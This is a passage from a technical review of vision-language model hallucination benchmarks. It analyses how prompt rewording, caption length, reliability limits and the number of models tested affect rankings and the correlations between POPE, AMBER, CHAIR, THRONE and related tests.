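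The 19 checkpoints that answered POPE show the same split. Five kept an accuracy of at least 75% on the reversed questions, losing between 1 and 5 points. The other 14 scored between 37% and 57%. The reversed test mostly measured whether a model could handle a negative question.

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to treat handling negation as a separate ability. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o negate 7,379 questions from 20 existing image benchmarks, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?", and offered two answers for each. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 points across 20 models. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 73.3% to 47.9%, just below chance, and InstructBLIP-7B from 55.3% to 28.9%. Most of these questions don't involve invented objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models saw too few negations in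 training, since only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

Scoring programs can also misread answers to negative questions. In English, "no" in reply to "Is there no sink?" can mean "No, there isn't one." A model that replies this way when the picture has no sink is correct, but a program that accepts only "yes" marks it wrong.

So the 0.36 correlation is a poor estimate of how merely rewording the questions would change POPE scores. Parallel forms of a psychological test should have about the same average and spread, but here average accuracy fell from 74% to 54%. The estimate is also imprecise. With 19 models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, even if we generously assume the models are independent. Testing these models with several positive wordings, as Li and colleagues did with LLaVA, would give a better estimate.

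### Reworded captioning prompts

The captioning prompts stayed positive and kept their meaning, so negation cannot explain why those scores changed. The main reason was length:

| Model | Words per caption, original | Words, reworded | CHAIR, original | CHAIR, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XXL) | 105 | 10 | 15.1% | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-13B) | 107 | 11 | 19.0% | 3.3% |
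| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 56 | 23 | 10.9% | 4.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74 | 72 | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Otter | 47 | 63 | 10.2% | 12.8% |

On AMBER images, switching from the original prompt to a synonymous one moved InstructBLIP (Vicuna-13B) from the highest hallucination rate of the 18 checkpoints to the third lowest. It also moved InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XXL) from fifteenth place to second on OpenCHAIR, as its captions shrank from 103 words to 10. Both models scored better because they wrote a sentence instead of a paragraph, and a sentence about the most obvious things in a photograph contains fewer mistakes. Neither had become better at recognizing what was in the images.

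Most of the instability comes from the InstructBLIP family. Leaving its four checkpoints out of Yan and colleagues' published AMBER scores raises the correlation between the original and reworded prompts from 0.53 to 0.87. Scores barely changed where rewording did not change caption length, as with LLaVA-1.5. This also means that averaging over several prompts won't always make the scores stable. *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* found that such averages are still inconsistent when two sets of prompts produce descriptions of very different lengths.

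Scores on judge-scored tests changed more than scores on the other tests when Yan and colleagues reran them, because the judge can grade similar responses differently. In the revised version, LLaVA-1.5-13B came first in both GAVIE runs, but InternLM-XComposer came second in one and outside the top five in the other.

### The limit on agreement between benchmarks

These reliabilities limit how strongly scores from different formats can correlate. The limit follows from classical test theory, in which each observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. For two tests, *X* = *T*x + *E*x and *Y* = *T*y + *E*y. The theory assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores and with each other.

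Reliability is the share of the variance in a test's scores that comes from true scores, or Var(*T*x) ÷ Var(*X*). Researchers estimate it by correlating two parallel forms, which have the same true scores and equal error variance. The forms share only *T*x, so their covariance is Var(*T*x). Their standard deviations are equal, so the product of the two is Var(*X*), and dividing the covariance by it gives the reliability.

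The errors also drop out of the covariance between two different tests, so Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*T*x, *T*y). But they still add to the spread of each test's scores, which is in the denominator of the correlation:

- *r*(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*T*x, *T*y) ÷ (σ*X* × σ*Y*)
- *r*(*X*, *Y*) = *r*(*T*x, *T*y) × (σ*T*x ÷ σ*X*) × (σ*T*y ÷ σ*Y*)
- *r*(*X*, *Y*) = *r*(*T*x, *T*y) × √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*)

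The second line multiplies and divides by the standard deviations of the true scores, and each ratio in it is the square root of a reliability. Since *r*(*T*x, *T*y) cannot exceed 1, the square root in the last line is the highest correlation we can expect between the two tests.

The choice of reliability figures could reverse a conclusion about whether POPE and AMBER's captions measure the same thing. The reworded-test figures give √(0.356 × 0.533), or about 0.44, while the figures for repeating the same test give √(0.9996 × 0.938), or about 0.97. Suppose the two benchmarks' scores correlate at 0.40 (after reversing the sign of one, so that higher is better on both). Dividing by 0.44 gives 0.92, which would suggest that the two formats measure almost the same thing and that noise lowers the observed correlation. Dividing by 0.97 gives 0.41, which would suggest that they measure largely different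 things.

Which figure is right depends on what counts as error. The repeat figures are suitable for checking whether the published POPE and AMBER scores agree, because the questions and prompts are fixed. For measuring fabrication in general, the effect of an arbitrary prompt also counts as error, and the repeat figures leave it out. But the reversed POPE questions overstate the error because they also test negation. Treating POPE as perfectly reliable and keeping AMBER's reworded figure gives a limit of 0.73 on the correlation between the two formats, and leaving out InstructBLIP as well raises it to 0.93. Unstable caption length could therefore explain much of a weak correlation in a set of models that includes InstructBLIP. In a set without it, unreliability would be a much less convincing explanation.

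### What agreement with people shows

POPE's correlation of 0.96 with human judgment breaks the same rule. If its reliability were really 0.356, its scores should not correlate above the square root of that, about 0.60, with any independent standard, even a perfect one.

Part of the explanation is that 0.36 is too low. The other part is that the human standard was not independent, because the expert judged the same responses that the benchmark had scored. When a model said yes to an absent sink because of the question's wording, POPE's program and the expert both marked it wrong. Errors that come from the questions therefore appear in both sets of scores and raise the correlation, whereas the formula assumes that errors are unrelated.

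The comparison therefore checks only the scoring, and the program is almost certain to agree with a person when the response is one word. The exceptions occur when the response is longer. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the model correctly identifies a backpack in the image but describes it as on the ground next to a truck. POPE counts the answer as correct, even though a woman is wearing the backpack and there is no truck.

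Scoring programs can miss many more errors in captions. One model described a photograph of two footballers and added that several other players were scattered around the field, yet its CHAIR score for hallucinated objects was zero because "player" is an object in the image. CHAIR and OpenCHAIR agree less with people partly because they check only for absent objects, whereas the expert marked any inconsistency with the image, including wrong colours and actions. The MMHal-Bench rating also rewards informativeness, which the expert was not asked to consider. But the judges made plain mistakes too. GPT-3.5 gave full marks on GAVIE to an answer that described an "NYPT" logo on a jacket, when the image showed an NYPD logo on a hoodie.

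The human judgments also have weaknesses. In the 2024 version, a single expert in language processing read the responses, taking about three hours per benchmark on average. With 100 items and up to 20 checkpoints, a benchmark had up to 2,000 responses, which leaves five or six seconds for each. That is enough time to read a yes or no, but half of the checkpoints wrote AMBER captions that averaged more than 70 words. The captioning benchmarks may have taken longer than average, but hurried reading could still have lowered their correlations. With only one reader, there is also no way to tell how closely two people would have agreed.

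A high correlation across models can also hide a lot of error. Six of the 19 checkpoints scored between 55% and 66% on POPE, and the other 13 scored between 77% and 83%. Any measure that separates these two groups will correlate strongly with POPE, even if it puts the 13 better models in a different order. In their revised version, Yan and colleagues found that more than 10% of the items in POPE and in AMBER's yes/no questions were invalid, which they attribute mainly to errors in the MS-COCO labels. Such items can bias every model's score by a similar amount without changing the correlation much.

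A stronger test would compare POPE scores with human judgments of other text the same models wrote, such as long descriptions of new images.

### Newer models

The reliability figures all come from 2023 models. Yan and colleagues later tested newer models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, but only on their own benchmark, HQH. Larger models seem to handle negation better. Zhang and colleagues found that Molmo-1B answered 32.2% of the negated questions correctly and Molmo-72B answered 74.5%. So reversing POPE's questions would probably change a ranking of today's best models less. But if those models all score about the same on POPE, even small changes in wording could reorder them.

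Researchers are still working on negation, and *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) extends the problem to questions that contain no "not", such as "Which object is missing from the table?" Models are also still sensitive to positive rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) asked models to judge whether a robot had carried out an instruction. When the instruction was reworded to describe the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched between success and failure on more than half of the robot's attempts. GPT-5.1 changed its verdicts about twice as often for this kind of rewording as for a simple change of words.

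How much the wording matters depends on the task. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared 48 equivalent ways of laying out multiple-choice questions about images. On one dataset, LLaVA-OneVision ranked from the top to near the bottom depending on the layout, while rankings on another dataset were fairly stable. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that changing the style of the markers drawn on an image could move accuracy by up to 21% and reorder leading models, but the same change made no significant difference on more traditional benchmarks. None of these studies measured hallucination scores, so they make it plausible that the problem persists but don't show how large it is for POPE or CHAIR.

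The age of the models matters less for research on mitigation methods, because some recent work still uses them. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reports its gains on POPE and CHAIR with LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the family whose captions shrank from a hundred words to ten when the prompt changed.

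## Do models rank the same on different hallucination benchmarks?

When Li and colleagues introduced POPE, they checked whether a model's yes/no answers matched its captions. They used InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which did not simply answer yes to everything. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned 664 objects, and it answered yes when asked about every one of them. MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned 1,034, and it answered yes to 961, or 93%. The objects that the models denied almost never appeared in their captions: none of InstructBLIP's 1,303 did, and only five of MiniGPT-4's 1,445. (The MiniGPT-4 figures are hard to reconcile, since 73 of the objects it mentioned did not get a yes. Replies that used neither word might explain the difference.)

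This is good evidence that captions and answers agree about objects in general, but most of the objects were in the images. Li and colleagues measured a CHAIRi of about 2.6% for InstructBLIP, so only about 17 of its 664 objects would be fabrications. MiniGPT-4's CHAIRi was 7% to 9%, depending on the prompt, which suggests 70 to 95 fabrications. The 73 objects that appeared in MiniGPT-4's captions but were not confirmed in its answers could therefore include most of its fabrications, even with overall agreement at 93%.

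Li and colleagues also did not report how often the objects a model wrongly affirmed appeared in its captions. This must have been rare for InstructBLIP, because it affirmed about 45% of the absent objects in the adversarial setting (roughly 670 of 1,500), but fewer than 4% of its captions contained an invented object. Those captions averaged eight words, so they had room for only two or three objects each.

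Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used LLaVA-1.5-7B to caption 500 MS-COCO images. They then asked the model whether each object it had fabricated was in the image, and deleted the object if it answered no. CHAIRi, the percentage of mentioned objects that are fabricated, fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. This drop corresponds to deleting about 5.5 of the 14.3 fabrications per 100 objects mentioned, so the model answered no for roughly 39% of its fabrications.

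*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on all the objects, real and invented, in 500 of the same model's descriptions. The model answered no to only about 10% of these objects. Agreement is much weaker for the invented objects, which are the ones a hallucination score counts.

### Free text and direct questions

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared how models rank in the two formats. It uses "Type I" for hallucinations in replies to open requests, such as "Describe this image in detail," and "Type II" for those in replies to direct questions with fixed answers. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car and did not mention a traffic light. When asked whether there was a traffic light, it answered yes and added that the man was near it.

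Their benchmark, THRONE, measures Type I hallucinations. Each model describes the 5,000 images in the MS-COCO 2017 validation set. A separate language model then receives each description without the image and answers, for each of the 80 object classes, whether the text implies that the object is present. Kaul and colleagues used three wordings of the question with three sizes of FLAN-T5, an open language model, which gives nine answers per class. They discarded the cases where the nine answers were not unanimous, which were between 2% and 9% of the total.

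THRONE avoids some errors of CHAIR's word matching, such as counting a "toilet seat" as a chair. When a model wrote that a fruit display would be inviting to shoppers, CHAIR counted the shoppers as people in the picture. From a manual check, Kaul and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of THRONE's judgments were wrong, compared with 8.8% of CHAIR's.

The main THRONE score combines precision *P*, the share of mentioned objects that are present, with object recall *R*. Kaul and colleagues calculate *P* and *R* separately for each class, average each of them over the classes, and put the two averages into this formula:

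- F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* ÷ (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

The formula gives precision more weight, but omissions still lower the score.

Kaul and colleagues tested 11 open models, each built on a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The models included InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl, Otter and three versions of LLaVA. Their scores on THRONE and POPE had a Spearman correlation of just 0.2. This measure depends only on how the models rank on each benchmark, not on the size of the gaps between their scores.

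Part of the problem might be that POPE samples only a few absent objects per image. Kaul and colleagues therefore built POPE-Complete, which has a question about each of the 80 classes for each of the 5,000 images, or 400,000 questions per model. Every model's F1 dropped. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 86.1% to 69.7%, and the older LLaVA-1.3 fell from 73.0% to 14.3%. Kaul and colleagues concluded that POPE severely underestimates Type II hallucinations.

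That is true of the number of false answers, but not of the rate. Half of the objects in POPE questions are present, whereas a typical MS-COCO image contains only about three of the 80 classes. With so many absent objects, even a low false-yes rate produces many false answers for each true one, and precision collapses. The false-yes rate can be recovered from the published precision and recall:

- false-yes rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (present objects ÷ absent objects)

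LLaVA-1.5 affirmed about 20% of absent objects on POPE and 2% on POPE-Complete. For LLaVA-1.3, the rates were 71% and about 46%. Both rates were lower on POPE-Complete, probably because most of the 80 classes are easy to rule out. Few models would report a giraffe in a kitchen, for example, while POPE's popular and adversarial settings use absent objects that models are more likely to report.

THRONE and POPE-Complete had a rank correlation of 0.4. The abstract of *THRONE* calls the two types of hallucination "often anti-correlated", but both reported correlations are positive.

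Kaul and colleagues also compared three pairs of models in which one is the successor of the other. The newer models generally did better on POPE and POPE-Complete but slightly worse on THRONE. However, they did not do worse when Kaul and colleagues ran THRONE on Objects365, an image collection with more object classes that none of the models had trained on:

| Older and newer model | THRONE score, MS-COCO | THRONE score, Objects365 |
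|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter v2, v2.1 | 68.7, 68.1 | 42.8, 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5, 75.2 | 44.9, 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3, LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5, 66.8 | 45.9, 48.4 |

On MS-COCO, two of the three declines are under one point, and LLaVA's is large. LLaVA-1.5 ranked ninth of the 11 models on MS-COCO and second on Objects365, with the same prompt and scoring method. Kaul and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two image collections after excluding one outlier. The correlation across all 11 models, calculated from their published scores, is about 0.70.

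### How little a few models can show

Eleven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to convert the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* that is roughly normally distributed:

- *z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))
- standard error of *z* = 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models

For a correlation of 0.5 across 11 models, *z* is 0.549 with a standard error of 0.354. The 95% confidence interval for *z*, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from −0.14 to 1.24, which converts to correlations from about −0.14 to 0.85. The data would be compatible with no relationship or with a strong one.

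The same calculation gives an interval of −0.45 to 0.71 for THRONE's correlation with POPE, and −0.26 to 0.81 for its correlation with POPE-Complete. The correlation of 0.2 with POPE is therefore evidence against near-perfect agreement, but it can't show that the two formats are unrelated. The rise to 0.4 with POPE-Complete also doesn't establish that a more complete set of questions improves agreement. The true intervals are probably wider, because the formula suits ordinary correlations better than rank correlations and assumes independent models, but several of these models belong to the same family.

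Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within roughly 0.1 would take about 220 models. Text benchmarks sometimes have results for that many. *BenchScope* (2026) used a public leaderboard of 4,576 language models and found a correlation of 0.96 between two general benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, with an interval of 0.95 to 0.97.

### Stronger agreement on AMBER

Models rank more similarly on AMBER's captions and yes/no questions than they do on THRONE and POPE. Wang and colleagues published both sets of AMBER scores for nine models from 2023. The correlation between the models' ranks by CHAIR on the captions and by F1 on the questions is 0.83, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.96.

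The F1 score also covers attributes and relations, so a stricter comparison uses only the questions about absent objects. The rate of wrong "yes" answers to these questions ranged from 10% for GPT-4V to 96% for the first LLaVA, and it correlates with caption CHAIR at 0.80. Among these nine models, those that invented more objects in captions also tended to say that more absent objects were present.

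Much of this agreement comes from three weak models, the original LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MiniGPT-4, which did badly in both formats. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.49, both for the full F1 and for the questions about absent objects. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL came first and second in both formats, but the four models below them appear in nearly opposite orders. From best to worst, they ranked CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 on captions, and InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM on F1. Four models could easily end up this way by chance, but someone choosing among them would pick a different model depending on which half of the benchmark they used.

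*Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a much larger analysis, found the same dependence on weak models. It compared the 50 best and 50 worst models on MMBench, a general test of visual skills. Most pairs of skills correlated above 0.6 among the worst models, and correlations were noticeably lower among the best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together.

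More recent AMBER results look less consistent. Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, published these baselines before applying any mitigation method:

| Model | CHAIRi, MS-COCO captions | CHAIR, AMBER captions | F1, AMBER yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.6% | 3.7% | 74.8% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 14.0% | 4.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.6% | 4.5% | 87.9% |

LLaVA-1.5 did best on the AMBER captions but worst on both the AMBER questions and the MS-COCO captions. Because its rank differed even between the two caption-based scores, the difference in format between captions and questions can't fully explain these results.

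The caption scores also differed between research groups. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, Jeong and colleagues' yes/no F1 scores are within half a point of those Wang and colleagues found in 2023. But Jeong and colleagues' CHAIR scores are about half as high (3.7% against 7.8% for LLaVA-1.5, and 4.6% against 8.8% for InstructBLIP), even though the captions covered about the same share of the objects. Different model versions or generation settings could explain the difference. The CHAIR gap between the two groups is several times larger than any gap between the three models in the table.

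### Eight newer models

Long, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *VOPE*, reported results for eight open models on POPE, MMHal-Bench and PhD, a set of yes/no questions written with the help of ChatGPT. They also measured what they call Hal-D. They asked each model about the objects in its own captions and, among those it confirmed, calculated the share that were not in the image. Hal-D leaves out inventions that the model takes back when asked, but Long and colleagues found that it gives similar results to CHAIR on captions. The table shows each score with the model's rank in parentheses:

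| Model | POPE, wrong answers | PhD (higher is better) | MMHal-Bench (higher is better) | Captions, Hal-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.2% (1) | 67.6 (3) | 3.7 (5=) | 7.3% (1) |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.5% (2) | 76.0 (1) | 4.8 (1) | 9.0% (2) |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | 14.8% (3) | 57.8 (7) | 3.8 (4) | 14.1% (7) |
| Gemma 3 | 15.4% (4) | 68.4 (2) | 3.6 (7) | 11.9% (6) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 15.7% (5) | 59.4 (5) | 4.2 (2) | 9.4% (3) |
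| InternVL2.5 | 17.7% (6) | 59.9 (4) | 3.9 (3) | 11.4% (4) |
| InternVL3.5 | 21.6% (7) | 58.7 (6) | 3.7 (5=) | 11.8% (5) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 22.1% (8) | 32.2 (8) | 2.1 (8) | 21.2% (8) |

These ranks give the following correlations:

| Benchmarks | All eight models | Without LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| POPE and PhD | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| POPE and captions | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| PhD and captions | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| MMHal-Bench and captions | 0.60 | 0.40 |
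| MMHal-Bench and PhD | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| MMHal-Bench and POPE | 0.38 | 0.07 |

All four measures put LLaVA-1.5 last, and removing that old model lowers every correlation. POPE and PhD both use yes/no questions, but they agree with each other no better than either agrees with the caption results. If the format largely determined the ranking, they should have agreed more. Eight models are too few to settle this, since even the correlation of 0.64 has an interval of −0.12 to 0.93.

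The model ranking on MMHal-Bench agrees least with the rankings on the yes/no tests, but MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and five of the eight models score between 3.6 and 3.9. If the ratings of single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points on the 0-to-6 scale, the standard error of a model's average is about 0.2, so the order of those five models is largely due to chance.

Long and colleagues emphasize the comparison between POPE and their own score, Hal-I. They asked models to write stories about images and then asked which of the objects in the story were in the picture. Hal-I is the share of denied objects that were in fact present. Qwen2.5-VL did best on POPE and worst on Hal-I, and across the eight models the two rankings have a correlation of −0.33. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that Hal-I captures something existing benchmarks miss. It probably does, but Hal-I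 counts wrong denials, which are omissions, so the negative correlation is not a disagreement between two measures of fabrication. A model that seldom answers yes would tend to do badly on Hal-I but affirm fewer absent objects.

### When scores bunch together

Correlations also fall when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that most models get about the same score. The differences between models shrink but the random error in each score does not, so error accounts for more of the variation in scores.

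When models have similar accuracy, random error can limit how well their POPE scores correlate with their scores on other benchmarks. With 3,000 questions and an accuracy of 88%, the random error from the choice of questions is about 0.6 percentage points. This error accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores if the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, but half of the variance if the standard deviation is only 0.6 points. In the second case, POPE could not correlate above 0.71 even with a perfect measure of the same thing, because the limit is the square root of the share of variance that is not error.

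POPE shows signs of saturation. Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 88.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a gap of three points between models released about two years apart. Since more than 10% of POPE's items may be invalid, scores may have little room to improve. But *VOPE* reports a wider spread of POPE scores, with accuracies from 78% to 88%, and the newer InternVL3.5 scores barely higher than LLaVA-1.5. How much models differ on POPE therefore depends on who ran it, and possibly on how they chose the absent objects.

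On AMBER, *SAVAA* (2026) reports CHAIR scores between 7.5% and 7.8% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, a range too narrow for a ranking to mean much. InternVL3.5 has the lowest score but also the largest share of captions with at least one invented object, at 62%, compared with 49% for LLaVA-NeXT.

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives hallucination rates for seven versions of GPT-5 and Gemini. On what appear to be its yes/no questions, the rates were close together but not low, ranging from 19.9% to 22.2%. On the other questions, they ranged from 28.8% to 44.7%, and all three GPT-5 models did better than all four Gemini models. The rank correlation between the two sets of questions is only about 0.2, which is unsurprising because the yes/no rates differ by at most 2.3 points.

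Model scores on HallusionBench still vary. In April 2026, Qwen3.5-27B led Wizwand's *Multimodal Hallucination Assessment on HallusionBench* leaderboard with 70.0%, followed by Qwen3-VL-32B with 67.4% and Qwen3-VL-235B with 66.7%. EXAONE 4.5 and GPT-5 mini both scored around 63%. Scores on Wizwand's January list of mostly smaller models, *Hallucination Control on HallusionBench*, range from 47.8% to 60.5%.

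Scores from different lists can't be combined. Qwen3-VL-8B has 57.1% on the January list and 71.4% on Wizwand's *Hallucination Evaluation on Hallusion*. The higher score would put it above much larger models from its own family. HallusionBench has several accuracy measures, and the lists may be using different ones. A correlation calculated from mixed scores would partly reflect who reported each one.

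### Two kinds of hallucination, or one kind measured badly?

Kaul and colleagues think that fabricating in free text and fabricating in reply to questions are different problems. The best evidence is that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned objects that weren't in an image, then denied they were there when asked about them directly. Because the image and the objects were the same both times, differences in images or object lists can't explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the model follows familiar language patterns when it writes freely, and that a direct question weakens their influence.

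*Hal-Eval* (2024) found a similar contrast for invented events rather than single objects. Most models handled events better than other types of hallucination in yes/no questions, but often invented events in long descriptions. *Hal-Eval* still considers yes/no questions good enough for testing hallucinated objects, attributes and relations.

A model's answers can contradict its captions without necessarily changing how models rank. If every model, when asked, denied 39% of the hallucinations in its captions, captions and questions would still rank the models in the same order. The rankings would differ only if this share varied widely between models, and Chen and colleagues reported it for only one model.

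The other possibility is that the benchmarks measure one tendency with a lot of error. If so, two tests in the same format should also disagree, and they often do. *Understanding Multimodal Hallucination with Parameter-Free Representation Alignment* (2024) compared ten models on POPE-style questions about two image collections. LLaVA-1.5-7B came fourth on images from Open Images and ninth on those from AMBER. The same model moved from ninth to second when THRONE's images changed. Tests with the same aim can also agree weakly in other areas. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlations between four visual mathematics benchmarks were not especially strong across 37 models.

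Measurement error clearly explains some of the disagreement and may explain most of it. The correlations between caption-based and yes/no fabrication scores are all positive, from 0.2 for THRONE and POPE to 0.8 for the two halves of AMBER, so the two formats are unlikely to measure unrelated or opposing tendencies. The correlations could still be positive only because better models do better at everything. A model that is far worse than others in one format will probably be worse in the other too, but a lead of a few points in one may not hold in the other.

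*THRONE* provides the best evidence for two separate kinds of fabrication, because its scores agreed much better across image collections (0.70, or 0.90 without the outlier) than with POPE (0.2). The *VOPE* results are evidence against this, because its two yes/no tests agreed no better with each other than with captions. A decisive study would need at least a hundred models of similar strength, with two caption tests and two question tests covering the same objects in the same images. If tests of the same type correlated at 0.9 but caption tests correlated with question tests at only 0.4, the case for two kinds of fabrication would be strong. If all of the correlations were around 0.4, the problem would more likely be the tests themselves.

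## Do the scores separate hallucination from general ability and scoring format?

Hallucination scores may agree only because the benchmarks all reflect general ability or share a format. Comparing these scores with scores on tests of other abilities, such as chart reading, can show whether they do. The largest study of this kind used text benchmarks.

### Fifty-six text benchmarks

Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen tested capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and 39 tested safety concepts, such as refusing harmful requests, bias and privacy. Papers use inconsistent terms for what their benchmarks measure, so Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks with similar aims under one label.

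They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the median model. They also dropped four whose rankings depended on whether models followed the required answer format. One of these required single-word replies, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had longer answers such as "west north", so the scoring program marked models wrong on those questions when they followed the instruction.

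Desai and colleagues calculated rank correlations across models for the remaining 48 benchmarks. Excluding summarization, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed no better on average than those with different labels. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of same-label capability benchmarks. Some safety benchmarks also seemed to measure a capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated 0.15 more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. HallusionBench also tests reasoning, so it has the same problem.

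A second analysis used the answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. It assumes that a model's chance of passing an item depends on the model's level on some trait, θ, and the item's difficulty, *b*:

- probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula twice, once with one θ per model shared across both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the results and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. If two benchmarks measure different things, the version with separate θs should predict clearly better.

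| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One knowledge test, one reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal test, one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Knowledge and reasoning look like one trait here, since separating them helps no more than separating two reasoning tests. Separation helps most for refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones), whose scores correlate at −0.42. But the formula cannot represent one trait that raises one score and lowers another, so a single tendency to refuse would also look like two traits. Fabrication and omission could be mistaken for two traits in the same way if a readiness to answer yes drives both.

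### Format against concept

Desai and colleagues then asked whether a shared format explained agreement between scores better than a shared concept. Format seemed to explain it better among bias tests. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same group from different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average.

For every pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they also estimated how strongly sharing a concept and sharing a format each predicted the pair's correlation, with the other held constant. When they grouped the benchmarks into three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by another model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they used only two groups, judge-scored and everything else, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and concept had no positive effect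 (−0.058). The gap between the two coefficients was larger among models released since October 2024 than among older ones, and it stayed the same when a different model judged four of the benchmarks.

The two-format result is weaker evidence than it looks because every judge-scored benchmark in this comparison tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks are judge-scored. Dividing the benchmarks by format is therefore almost the same as dividing them into refusal and everything else. Reasoning and comprehension tests count as sharing a format but not a concept. If their scores correlate because better models do better at both, the regression attributes that correlation to format.

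The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judge-scored refusal tests. A format effect would produce this pattern, but this is only one benchmark. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with those of two reasoning tests. In the item-level analysis, however, separate traits for the refusal test and each reasoning test predicted answers better than one shared trait, by 0.030 and 0.035, well above the usual gain for capability tests.

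None of the 56 benchmarks uses images. The closest to a hallucination benchmark is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models give truthful answers, and Desai and colleagues count it as a knowledge test. Their result therefore applies to POPE, CHAIR and MMHal-Bench only by analogy. It makes a format effect plausible there, although Long and colleagues' small comparison of vision-language models did not show one.

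### How a general factor makes unrelated tests agree

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability from their correlations. This matters because general ability accounts for much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten common benchmarks across 156 models and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark's correlation with that factor (its loading) was above 0.76.

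Suppose that each test score is the sum of general ability *G* and something specific to that test, all in standardized units:

- *X* = λx × *G* + specific part of *X*
- *Y* = λy × *G* + specific part of *Y*

If the specific parts are unrelated, the tests share only *G*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, λx × λy. Two tests with loadings of 0.76 would then correlate at 0.58. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) also found a general factor, on which models with more parameters scored higher. Kearns gives its average loading as 0.81 and the average correlation between tests as 0.73. General ability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.66 (0.81²), which is most of the 0.73.

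Scores can correlate strongly even when the tests look different. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), scores on a test of how models handle a change of topic in conversation had correlations above 0.93 with several safety scores, including one for ethics. *BenchScope* estimates that the six benchmarks on a large public leaderboard carry about as much information as 1.66 independent ones. The most distinctive of the six was IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

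### Do hallucination scores track general visual ability?

HallusionBench seems to. *PairBench* (2025) tests how well models compare images, which has little to do with inventing objects. Across 23 open and closed models, its main score had these rank correlations with other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Correlation with image comparison |
|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 0.89 |
| MMBench (general visual skills) | 0.81 |
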